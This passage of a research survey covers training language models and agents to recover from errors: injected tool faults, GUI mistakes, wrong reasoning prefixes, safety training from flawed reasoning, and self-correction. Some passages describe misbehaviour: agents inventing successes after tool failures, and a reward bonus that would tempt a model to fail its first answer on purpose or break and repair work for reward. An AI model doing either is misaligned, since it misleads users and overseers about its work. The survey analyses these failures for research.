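| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 / 37.5 | 33.5 / 60.4 | 73.3 / 66.3 | 81.7 / 72.4 | 94.7 / 79.5 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 / 52.9 | 51.4 / 56.8 | 81.2 / 70.9 | 89.9 / 62.0 | 96.1 / 81.2 |
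| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 / 17.5 | 49.2 / 47.3 | 48.6 / 42.7 | 63.4 / 68.9 | 79.8 / 78.7 |

The complete system recovered most often with every model. It also reported false successes less often. With Gemma, the share of failures that did not end in an invented success rose from 29.0% to 82.6%. (The paper gives Gemma's task success as 78.4% in one place and 87.4% in another.)

Without retrieval, training on recoveries raised the recovery rate for three of the four models by 29 to 40 points compared with training on successful runs, and left Llama's unchanged. It raised task success for only two of the four. The trained models also recovered less often than CRITIC and than ToolReflect, a baseline trained on pairs of wrong and corrected calls. Adding retrieval raised the recovery rate by a further 15 to 31 points.

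Vuddanti and colleagues did not test retrieval on an untrained model. The closest substitute is their version of CRITIC, in which a second model checks each call for errors and the agent picks a repair from a list of correct ones. The full system beat CRITIC by 6 to 16 points in recovery, which is a rough estimate of what training adds once an agent can look up a repair.

All these figures depend heavily on GPT-5, which wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools during the tests and graded the results against guidelines on the expected recovery. A high score may partly reflect how closely an agent's recoveries match the kind GPT-5 writes and rates highly. The tasks are also very short. The reported efficiency scores imply about 3.2 steps per task for the full system with Gemma and 2.1 for untrained Gemma.

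Vuddanti and colleagues report that the system retained 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools. This percentage is relative to its earlier score, not a recovery rate, and no table shows the underlying rates. Most of the remaining failures involved logging in to a particular service or paging through its results. A separate test on unseen errors adds little because its reported recovery rates are the same as those in the main test.

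Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested a combination that PALADIN lacks, training with injected faults plus run-time advice. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on retail customer-service tasks with injected faults, then tested it on 402 other retail tasks. The advice consisted of a list of alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents recover from each fault. With neither training nor advice, the model completed 20.1% of the faulty tasks. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, advice alone to 36.9%, and the two together to 40.8%. The order was the same for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which completed 33.3% with neither, 37.4% with training, 39.3% with advice and 41.4% with both.

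Advice helped more than training in this experiment too. The comparison favours the advice somewhat, because its estimates kept updating from the results of earlier test episodes. But the trained model had practised with the advice in view, so the 26.4% reflects what it retained after the advice was removed. When the tools worked, the trained model with advice did about as well as the untrained model, completing 63.9% of tasks compared with 64.3%. Each result comes from a single training run.

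### GUI-Reflection

Agents that work through a screen can practise on injected errors of their own. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) created such errors from recordings of successful phone use, without running a phone. The correction always comes at the next step.

Their first method changes the goal and keeps the action. Suppose a recording shows someone tapping an alarm's time to edit it. A language model rewrites the goal as "turn this alarm on", so the same tap becomes a plausible mistake, and the recorded next screen shows its result. The model then writes the next step, in which the agent recognises the mistake and either corrects it directly or presses the back button. If the agent presses back, the researchers assume the phone returns to the earlier screen and add a step with a new attempt. This method produced 17,557 examples.

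The second method keeps the goal and inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. The screen stays the same, so the researchers can reuse the screenshot. They add a remark about the wasted action to the reasoning for the next, correct step. This produced another 15,394 examples. In both methods the wrong action appears only in the history, so the model doesn't learn to perform it.

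Wu and colleagues compared agents on harder phone tasks after three rounds of practice on easier ones. An agent that practiced without the injected examples completed 14.6% of the harder tasks, and one that practiced with them completed 23.6%. When the practice rounds also included corrections of the agent's own mistakes, success rose to 34.7%. These figures measure success on whole tasks, so they don't measure recovery separately.

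Wu and colleagues tested detection separately by showing models two consecutive screenshots and asking whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. The base model recognised 51.1% of the unsuccessful actions. Ordinary training on interface data reduced this to 21.6%, because the model came to answer "yes" almost every time. Adding exercises in checking and undoing actions raised it to 93.5%, with an overall accuracy of 87.6% across successful and unsuccessful actions. Models can evidently learn to check a single action from constructed examples. But the mistake in these examples is always in the most recent action, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not adequately cover planning errors.

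### Faults that announce themselves and faults that don't

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated a faulty result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by coincidence. An instruction to check every result made no difference in the one pair of models that received it.

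The measured effect of missing a silent fault depends on which outcomes the test covers. *When Tools Fail* (2026), by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, introduces the ToolMaze benchmark and reports that recovery rates were 37.15% lower after silent faults than after explicit errors. In Kraishan's tests, a wrong value had almost no effect on the final state of the environment, which matched the same model's fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. But Kraishan compares only the state of the environment, so the comparison doesn't detect a wrong answer to the user, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on.

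An agent can also turn a reported error into a silent failure by inventing the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication.

Training may help most with silent faults, since an agent can't look up a fault it hasn't noticed. In tests by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, run-time advice raised success after server errors from 6.2% to 31.2%, and training added only 3.6 points. After altered facts, advice lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, while advice and training together raised it to 39.8%. These results suggest a pattern, but training helped less with stale data than with altered facts, and the researchers treat these differences as descriptive.

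Even when a fault is reported, an agent may respond wrongly because of how the message is presented. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, varied how the harness delivers an error without changing the models' weights. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was correct. When the harness removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

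Removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop after a permanent error, which was the correct response. The model stopped in 95% of cases with the original format, but in only 2% when the harness removed the call and added a note with advice. When the harness kept the call and put the same note in a new user turn, the model stopped every time. Adding a note this way raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, but it had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks.

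Some of the apparent lack of skill is therefore due to formatting, which developers can fix without training. The results also suggest a risk that a model trained to recover from errors in one harness's format will respond differently when another harness presents the same error, though Woo and colleagues did not test this in trained models.

An agent also needs another turn to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated a memory fault by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a model, damaging the agent rather than its tools. When this led to malformed tool calls, the three models they tested still completed the task in 3.3%, 24.4% and 25.9% of cases. Some agents noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened, and others compared their call with the tool's description and rewrote it.

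No agent recovered from a token storm, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. Such output contains no action, so the harness ended the run. Recovery training can't help with this fault unless the harness lets the agent try again. The models also had to recover with the damaged weight still in place, so the recovery rates for malformed calls probably understate what an undamaged model could do. Other bit flips produced fluent, valid actions with a wrong number or the wrong recipient, which neither the harness nor a dictionary of error messages would catch.

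### What a model may learn from the injector

Injecting faults gives researchers more control than natural failures do, because they can produce rare conditions on demand and choose which response is correct. It is also cheap. PALADIN and GUI-Reflection together contain more than 80,000 examples, and neither needed human annotators to write the repairs.

A model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the fault injector. In Bench2Robust, a tool never has more than two random faults in a row, so a model that always tries three times will get a clean response from any tool that isn't blocked. The gains did not depend on that exact limit. When the researchers allowed three faults in a row during testing, the trained model with advice still scored 19.9 points higher than the untrained one.

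A more worrying habit is repeating a timed-out call without first checking whether it went through. The Bench2Robust injector never runs a call that it times out, so repeating the call is always safe, and a model that has practised only on such retries has had no reason to check. In real use, a payment may go through just before the connection drops, and a second attempt would then pay twice. Woo and colleagues warn about this and would limit retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

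Knowing when to give up is also hard to teach by reinforcement learning with a success check. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues include episodes in which every route is blocked, but the verifier can't mark an impossible task as complete, so an agent gets no reward for stopping correctly. They chose not to add one because the model might then learn to stop too early. Stopping correctly is easier to teach by fine-tuning, because a teacher model can write the explanation to the user, as GPT-5 does in PALADIN.

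There is little evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of task. Without advice, the model that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained on retail tasks gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on a function-calling benchmark. It showed no reliable gain on telecom tasks. All of these tests used the same injector as the training.

Injected errors differ from the errors agents make themselves, and a fixed collection of them also goes out of date as the model stops making some errors and starts making others during training. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) cites this mismatch as a reason to build corrections from the model's current failures.

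## Training from wrong partial reasoning

Math problems make it easy to train a model on its own current mistakes. Solving a written problem involves no files or screens, so a saved failure state is just the text of the question and the beginning of a wrong solution. Researchers paste that text into the model's context and let the model write the rest. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. They mask the loss on the pasted text.

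*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example problem about a school with between 150 and 200 students. When one student is absent, the rest divide equally into six sections, and the task is to add up all the possible enrolments. The pasted solution correctly expresses the enrolment as 6k + 1, but it wrongly lists 103 and 109 as being between 150 and 200, and it ends with 193 + 199 = 392. Without being told that the solution contained an error, the trained model wrote "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", worked out that k runs from 25 to 33, and reached the correct total of 1,575.

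### How untrained models respond to wrong reasoning

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often recover from a single bad step without special training. For *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered one step in chains that nine such models had written for problems all nine could solve. In most settings, at least five of eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Models often wrote "Wait" or another expression of doubt right after the change. After a wrong step, eight of the nine wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original chains. Accuracy fell most consistently when the researchers rephrased the chain in a more confident style without changing the mathematics.

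In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much weaker recovery. They inserted complete but wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply, and adding "But wait, let me think again" restored only part of it.

The two results are compatible if recovery depends on how much wrong reasoning the model starts from. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers cut failed solutions to competition problems at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples they show, the success rate stayed high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and remained low for later ones. The cut point therefore determines how hard it is for the model to recover.

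### Failure-prefix conditioning

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) turns this choice into an algorithm for saturated problems, which a model answers correctly almost every time. A model learns little from such problems through ordinary reinforcement learning, because a group of attempts rarely includes a failure to learn from.

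Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already answered 82.6% of attempts correctly on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The procedure has six steps:

1. Have the model answer every question 128 times, and keep the questions with 121 to 127 correct answers. This left 2,147 questions.
2. Take one wrong answer to each question.
3. Cut the wrong answer after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine candidate prefixes.
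4. Have the model continue 32 times from each prefix, and record the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
5. Keep the prefix whose success rate is closest to 50%.
6. Train the model by reinforcement learning on the question plus that prefix, with 16 continuations per group.

Step 5 picks the prefix s that minimises |p(q, s) − 0.5|, where p(q, s) is the success rate on question q after that prefix. The success rate usually falls as the prefix gets longer, though not always steadily, so one of the nine cuts tends to give a rate near 0.5.

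### Why a success rate near 50% helps

The reward r is either 1 or 0, so r² equals r, and both have the mean p, the success rate. The variance of r is the mean of r² minus the square of the mean of r, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). The standard deviation is therefore √(p(1 − p)).

GRPO divides by this standard deviation when it computes advantages, so in a large group each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Correct answers make up a share p of the group, so their combined weight is p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). The wrong answers have the same combined weight with the opposite sign. A question's total influence on the model is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

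| Success rate (p) | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.218 | +0.23 | −4.36 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.003% |

Lowering a question's success rate from 95% to 50% multiplies its influence by about 2.3. The last column also matters, because a group with identical rewards gives the model no training signal. Almost half of all groups have identical rewards at 95% success, and 88% do at 127 correct answers out of 128.

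This derivation is for GRPO, but Kim and colleagues trained with a variant called Dr.GRPO. In its original form, Dr.GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a question's influence is proportional to p(1 − p) instead. This value rises more than fivefold, from 0.0475 at 95% success to 0.25 at 50%, which strengthens the case for harder starting points.

The variance argument concerns only the strength of the training signal. Any question with a 50% success rate has the same weight, whether or not a wrong prefix made it hard. So the argument alone gives no reason to expect that training on failure prefixes improves recovery more than training on new questions of medium difficulty.

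### Accuracy from a clean start

Kim and colleagues compared the trained models on five sets of competition problems, from MATH500 to the much harder HMMT25. In every test, the models started from the question alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the five sets.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 saturated questions without prefixes | 40.7% |
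| The 2,898 MATH questions with at most 120 of 128 answers correct | 41.7% |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| The saturated questions with prefixes near 50% success | 44.5% |
| The saturated questions with each wrong answer cut at half its length | 44.3% |

Training on the saturated questions barely helped without prefixes, but with prefixes it helped about as much as training on the same number of new questions. The half-point lead over new questions is weak evidence that the prefixed questions are better, because the new, medium-difficulty questions need longer solutions. When Kim and colleagues raised the length limit for those questions from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, the average from training on them rose to 44.4%.

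The exact target success rate also mattered little, as the table of standard deviations suggests. Targets of 25% and 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, and the standard deviation at either target is only 13% lower than at 50%. A fixed cut at half the length did as well and avoids the search for the best prefix, which used 1.94 billion tokens. Finding the saturated questions used another 3.32 billion, though Kim and colleagues estimate that sampling in stages would reduce this to 0.64 billion.

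When Kim and colleagues combined the prefixed questions with the 2,898 harder MATH questions, accuracy was 42.3%, lower than with the prefixed questions alone. They suggest that many of the added questions soon became saturated and diluted the rest, but they did not test this.

After 600 training steps, further training on the same prefixes brought no improvement. Collecting new wrong answers from the updated model and training for another 600 steps raised the average to 45.0%, a small gain for a second round of sampling.

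### Recovery and its cost

To test recovery separately, Kim and colleagues selected 131 MATH500 questions that every model in the comparison had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. They gave each model the opening of one of its own wrong answers and measured how often it still succeeded. They then repeated the test with correct answers. These are the results when the model inherited the first 30% of an answer:

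| Training | No prefix | After a wrong opening | After a correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Saturated questions without prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium-difficulty questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Prefixes near 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Prefixes cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

After a wrong opening, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points for the models trained on failure prefixes, 12 points for the untrained model, and 17 points for the model trained on new questions. This is the best evidence that the method teaches something beyond general ability, because the model trained on new questions was just as accurate as the models trained on failure prefixes when there was no prefix.

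But the models trained on failure prefixes also gained less from a correct opening, about 12 points instead of 20. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but it also raises doubts about what the models learned. A model that detects errors should reject wrong openings and keep using correct ones, whereas these models made less use of both. Every prefix in their training came from a wrong answer, so a model could earn rewards by discarding whatever opening it was given and starting again. Mixing correct openings into the training might discourage this, but Kim and colleagues did not try it.

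### Where the wrong reasoning comes from

The wrong openings can come from a model other than the one being trained. Xu and colleagues took theirs from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used them to train Qwen3-4B. During training, they lengthened the opening for a problem when the model succeeded on it more than 75% of the time and shortened it when the model succeeded less often. Average accuracy over five reasoning tests was 42.2%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO.

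Wrong openings that the model itself wrote before training gave 40.7%. They disrupted the model more at first but lost most of their effect as it improved, which is consistent with the staleness that Kim and colleagues found. Random tokens gave 40.5%, so about a third of the gain over GRPO may not come from learning from mistakes. The trained model also wrote nearly twice as much per answer during training as the GRPO model, and longer reasoning alone can raise accuracy.

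Inserting a chosen error gives researchers more control. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a single opening step with one mistake. The mistake was either a calculation error, such as a flipped sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. In one case, the step inverts the fraction in the formula for the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides, giving 180n/(n − 2) degrees. For a heptagon, this gives 252 degrees, which is impossible, so a model that checks the value can catch the mistake.

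They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 problems and tested it on 100 others, with and without a flawed first step.

| Training | Correct without a flawed step | Correct after a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Problems without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Amjith and colleagues conclude that training on both kinds of error improves recovery without reducing ordinary accuracy, and that training without errors may make a model more vulnerable to them. The order of the results is plausible, but the test is too small to confirm it. With 100 problems, the standard error of each score after a flawed step is about 4 points. The difference between 19% and 24% is five problems, and between 19% and 20% it is one. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap.

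Another way to control difficulty is to corrupt a correct solution. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a game in which a model replaces part of a correct solution with coherent but wrong reasoning, and then has to reach the right answer. The method uses only questions that the model solves reliably, so its failures are mostly caused by the misleading text rather than a lack of ability.

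Researchers can also use wrong openings for supervised fine-tuning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on correct continuations of its own wrong openings, with loss masking. Inserted errors have worked less well. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a negative result on problems as simple as small multiplications and Sudoku. It builds on earlier findings that models correct themselves poorly when the training mistakes differ from their own.

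### Overriding flawed safety reasoning

The largest gains from this kind of training are in safety, where a model's reasoning may lead it to help with a harmful request. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RECAP. For a harmful request, RECAP starts the model's reasoning with another model's thoughts about how to comply. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), it starts with reasons to refuse. The model earns a high reward only by overriding the opening, so it can't succeed by refusing every request.

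They trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the safety prompts began with 500 words of flawed reasoning, and the maths problems had none. The comparison models trained on the same prompts without flawed openings, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Flawed reasoning inserted? | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
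|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to openly harmful requests | Yes | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to openly harmful requests | No | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | No | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | No | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The tests without inserted text matter most because they show that practice from flawed openings also changed how the model behaves from a clean start. On WildJailbreak, the larger model improved by a similar amount, from 77.6% with DAPO to 91.7% with RECAP. On the same benchmark, models reconsidered their reasoning in 74.2% of cases after RECAP training, compared with 43.9% after DAPO.

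Training still has to include some requests where the model starts its reasoning from scratch. When every harmful request came with a flawed opening, the model didn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself, and its safety scores were lower than when only some requests had one. Supplying safe openings produced worse results than supplying none, apparently because the model could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning it was given.

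Recovery is easier with harmful requests than in mathematics, because a model can refuse at any point, whatever it has already written, but must find the right value to answer a maths problem. Peng and colleagues leave flawed maths reasoning as an open problem, because many paths lead to right and wrong answers and it is unclear which mistakes are worth practising on.

### Starting from a correct opening

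The variance argument also applies to problems that a model almost never solves, where p is close to 0 and a helpful opening can raise it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model then practised on the 1,000 original problems and on 3,000 versions with correct openings, with the openings masked.

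These openings are "off-policy", meaning the current model would be very unlikely to write them. Fine-tuning on such solutions made the model's output less varied, which limited what later reinforcement learning could discover. PrefixRL uses them only as starting points. It reached the same training reward as the best alternative, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions.

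When Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems that included the opening of a solution, its success on the same problems without openings also rose, although more slowly if the openings were very long. They call this back-generalization. The model did not simply memorise the openings. On one problem, more than half of them mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, but the model gradually switched to another theorem that had appeared in under 2% of its answers. Setlur and colleagues also prove that training on the mixture favours the same best policy as training on the original problems. The proof assumes that the openings come from correct solutions, so it doesn't cover failure prefixes.

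The difficulty of the problems probably explains why correct openings helped in PrefixRL but did harm in other experiments. Xu and colleagues found that correct openings from their weak model lowered average accuracy to 36.6%, below ordinary GRPO. A weak model's correct solutions presumably come from easier problems, where a correct opening pushes the success rate towards 100% and removes the training signal. This reasoning favours correct openings for problems that are too hard and wrong ones for problems that are too easy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes another method for hard problems. It adjusts the length of the helpful opening during training to keep success near a target, then shortens it to nothing so that the final model works without one.

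### When the mistake is outside the text

In all these maths experiments, a mistake exists only as words in the model's context. The model can write "let's start again" and return to the original problem, using some extra tokens. An agent that has typed March's figures over February's can't recover this way, because reasoning alone won't restore the old figures.

The reward doesn't separate these skills either. A model that finds and corrects the faulty line gets the same reward of 1 as a model that ignores the opening and solves the problem from scratch, as it might in a second attempt at a whole answer. Starting from scratch is reasonable in a short maths problem, but for an agent 200 steps into a task it may take too much time or compute, and it could repeat actions such as sending an email.

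Xu and colleagues also tested their method on tasks with an external state. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, a weak model acted first and the model being trained continued from the state it left. Success rose from 80.7% with ordinary GRPO to 96.3% in familiar settings, and from 79.9% to 88.1% in new ones. They describe this as transfer from mathematical reasoning, but they trained a separate model in ALFWorld. The result therefore shows that the training method works in both domains, but not that a model trained to recover from errors in mathematics can do so in household tasks, let alone in a workbook.

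Starting a coding agent partway through a task requires rebuilding the code and tool outputs, not just pasting in text. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which also adjusts starting points to get informative success rates, does this by rerunning the agent's saved actions before the model continues.

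## Training models to correct their own answers

In the maths experiments above, researchers supplied a wrong opening and trained the model on what followed. In failure-prefix conditioning, for example, they took the openings from answers collected before training. A model can also practise on an attempt it has just written. Nobody tells it whether the attempt is right and no tool returns an error message, so it has to find any mistake by checking its own work.

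A model can correct its own answer by revising or by backtracking. When it revises, it finishes an answer, rereads it and writes a second one. For example, an agent might complete a quarterly workbook and then go over every sheet again. When it backtracks, it abandons a line of work partway through and continues from an earlier point. The agent might realise at step 10 that the March figures are in the wrong column and return to where it stood after step 5.

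### Early attempts with prompting

Researchers first tried prompting models to revise their answers. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, had a model criticise its own answer and then improve it, and researchers reported gains from both. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they weren't told whether the first answer was right. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the disagreement to differences in set-up. Reflexion used the correct answers during revision, and Self-Refine began with weak prompts, which left more room for improvement.

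Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 1.5 Flash corrects its own answers. After the model answered each of 500 competition problems from MATH, they gave it the same instruction to correct any error in its solution. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

### Why fine-tuning on corrections fell short

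Kumar and colleagues tried two ways to fine-tune a model on examples of good revisions built from its own answers. STaR keeps the records in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers unchanged. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they propose instead.

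| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

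(The last two columns are shares of all problems.)

One cause of the poor results is the same mismatch seen with injected errors. The training data contain old mistakes, and the model soon makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened in programming, where a model trained with Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

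The other cause is that models learn to leave the second answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", and the fifth row of the table is an extreme case. Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers removes the mismatch but not the collapse. When they trained a model this way with a plain reward for correct answers, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can get the full reward on a training problem by correcting a wrong first answer, or by getting the first answer right and copying it. Copying is easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong.

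### The two stages of SCoRe

In SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), the model writes a new first attempt and a new second attempt during training, so it always practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the first and second attempts, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The first stage rewards only the second attempt and holds the first one still. It maximises the average of

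r₂ − β · KL(first attempt, original model)

where KL is a measure of how far the model's first answers have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to write a better second one.

The second stage starts from that model and rewards both attempts. The first attempt receives r₁, and the second receives r₂ plus a bonus for improvement, α(r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10. A lighter penalty keeps both attempts from drifting too far.

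SCoRe was the first method to produce a clearly positive gain from a second attempt without outside help. On MATH, the trained model's second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than its first. Kumar and colleagues also describe this as a 15.6-point improvement over the original model, whose second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than its first. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. But the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, up from just under 10%.

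Both stages contributed. The second attempt gained 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe's final accuracy of 64.4% is 2.6 points higher than the 61.8% reached by ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt, but the model has to write two answers to get it. The second answers seem to be a good use of computation. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 attempts and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

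### How a reward for improvement can go wrong

A bonus for improvement can encourage a model to do badly at first. Suppose the reward were only r₂ − r₁, the second answer's score minus the first's, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that tries both times and gets 60% of its first answers and 65% of its second answers right would average 0.05 per problem. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer first, then gets 60% of its second answers right, would average 0.60, even though its final answers are worse.

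Adding the ordinary rewards for both attempts doesn't remove this incentive. These are the rewards with SCoRe's value of α = 10:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 11r₂ − 9r₁, so the honest model would average 1.75 and the other model 6.6. A correct first answer lowers the total whenever α is above 1, and Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1.

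SCoRe avoids the problem because it never uses the total reward. Training adjusts the first attempt according to r₁ alone, so the model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong. r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt, so it can increase its reward only by answering correctly. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, which suggests that the model did not learn to fail on purpose.

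The table also shows that a right second answer is worth 11 more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. On average, then, the bonus has the same effect as giving the second attempt eleven times the weight, and it doesn't favour correcting a wrong answer over keeping a right one.

An agent that receives one score for a whole episode, as in standard GRPO, would not have SCoRe's protection. If its score included a bonus for each repair, it could overwrite February's figures, restore them and earn the bonus. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related failure in a training run with separate rewards for desired behaviours. At step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The proposed remedy is to reward the behaviours only when the final answer is correct. That wouldn't stop an agent from breaking and repairing the workbook, because the finished workbook would be correct.

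### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

A model that revises a finished answer has already used tokens on everything after the mistake. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to correct mistakes as soon as it made them. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems, in which each quantity depends on others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known.

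A program can insert such mistakes reliably. Before some correct steps, it added the name of a quantity that the model couldn't calculate yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". Every pretraining run used the same number of tokens, so models that saw more mistakes saw fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows accuracy on problems that needed 23 operations and average accuracy over all the tests, including a harder family of problems.

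| Training data | 23 operations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Mistakes before 5% of steps | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| Mistakes before 20% of steps | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Mistakes before 50% of steps | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistakes before 50% of steps, with loss masking | 94.8% | 97.7% |

Loss masking made little difference to accuracy, although it seems essential in the common recipe for training agents. Ye and colleagues explain that when only 20% of steps begin with a mistake, a correct step is still the most likely continuation. The model trained on this data went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. When half the steps began with a mistake, the model went back two to four times per problem, and masking reduced that number. For an agent, a mistake does more harm than wasting a few tokens, so the result is a poor reason to drop masking when training agents.

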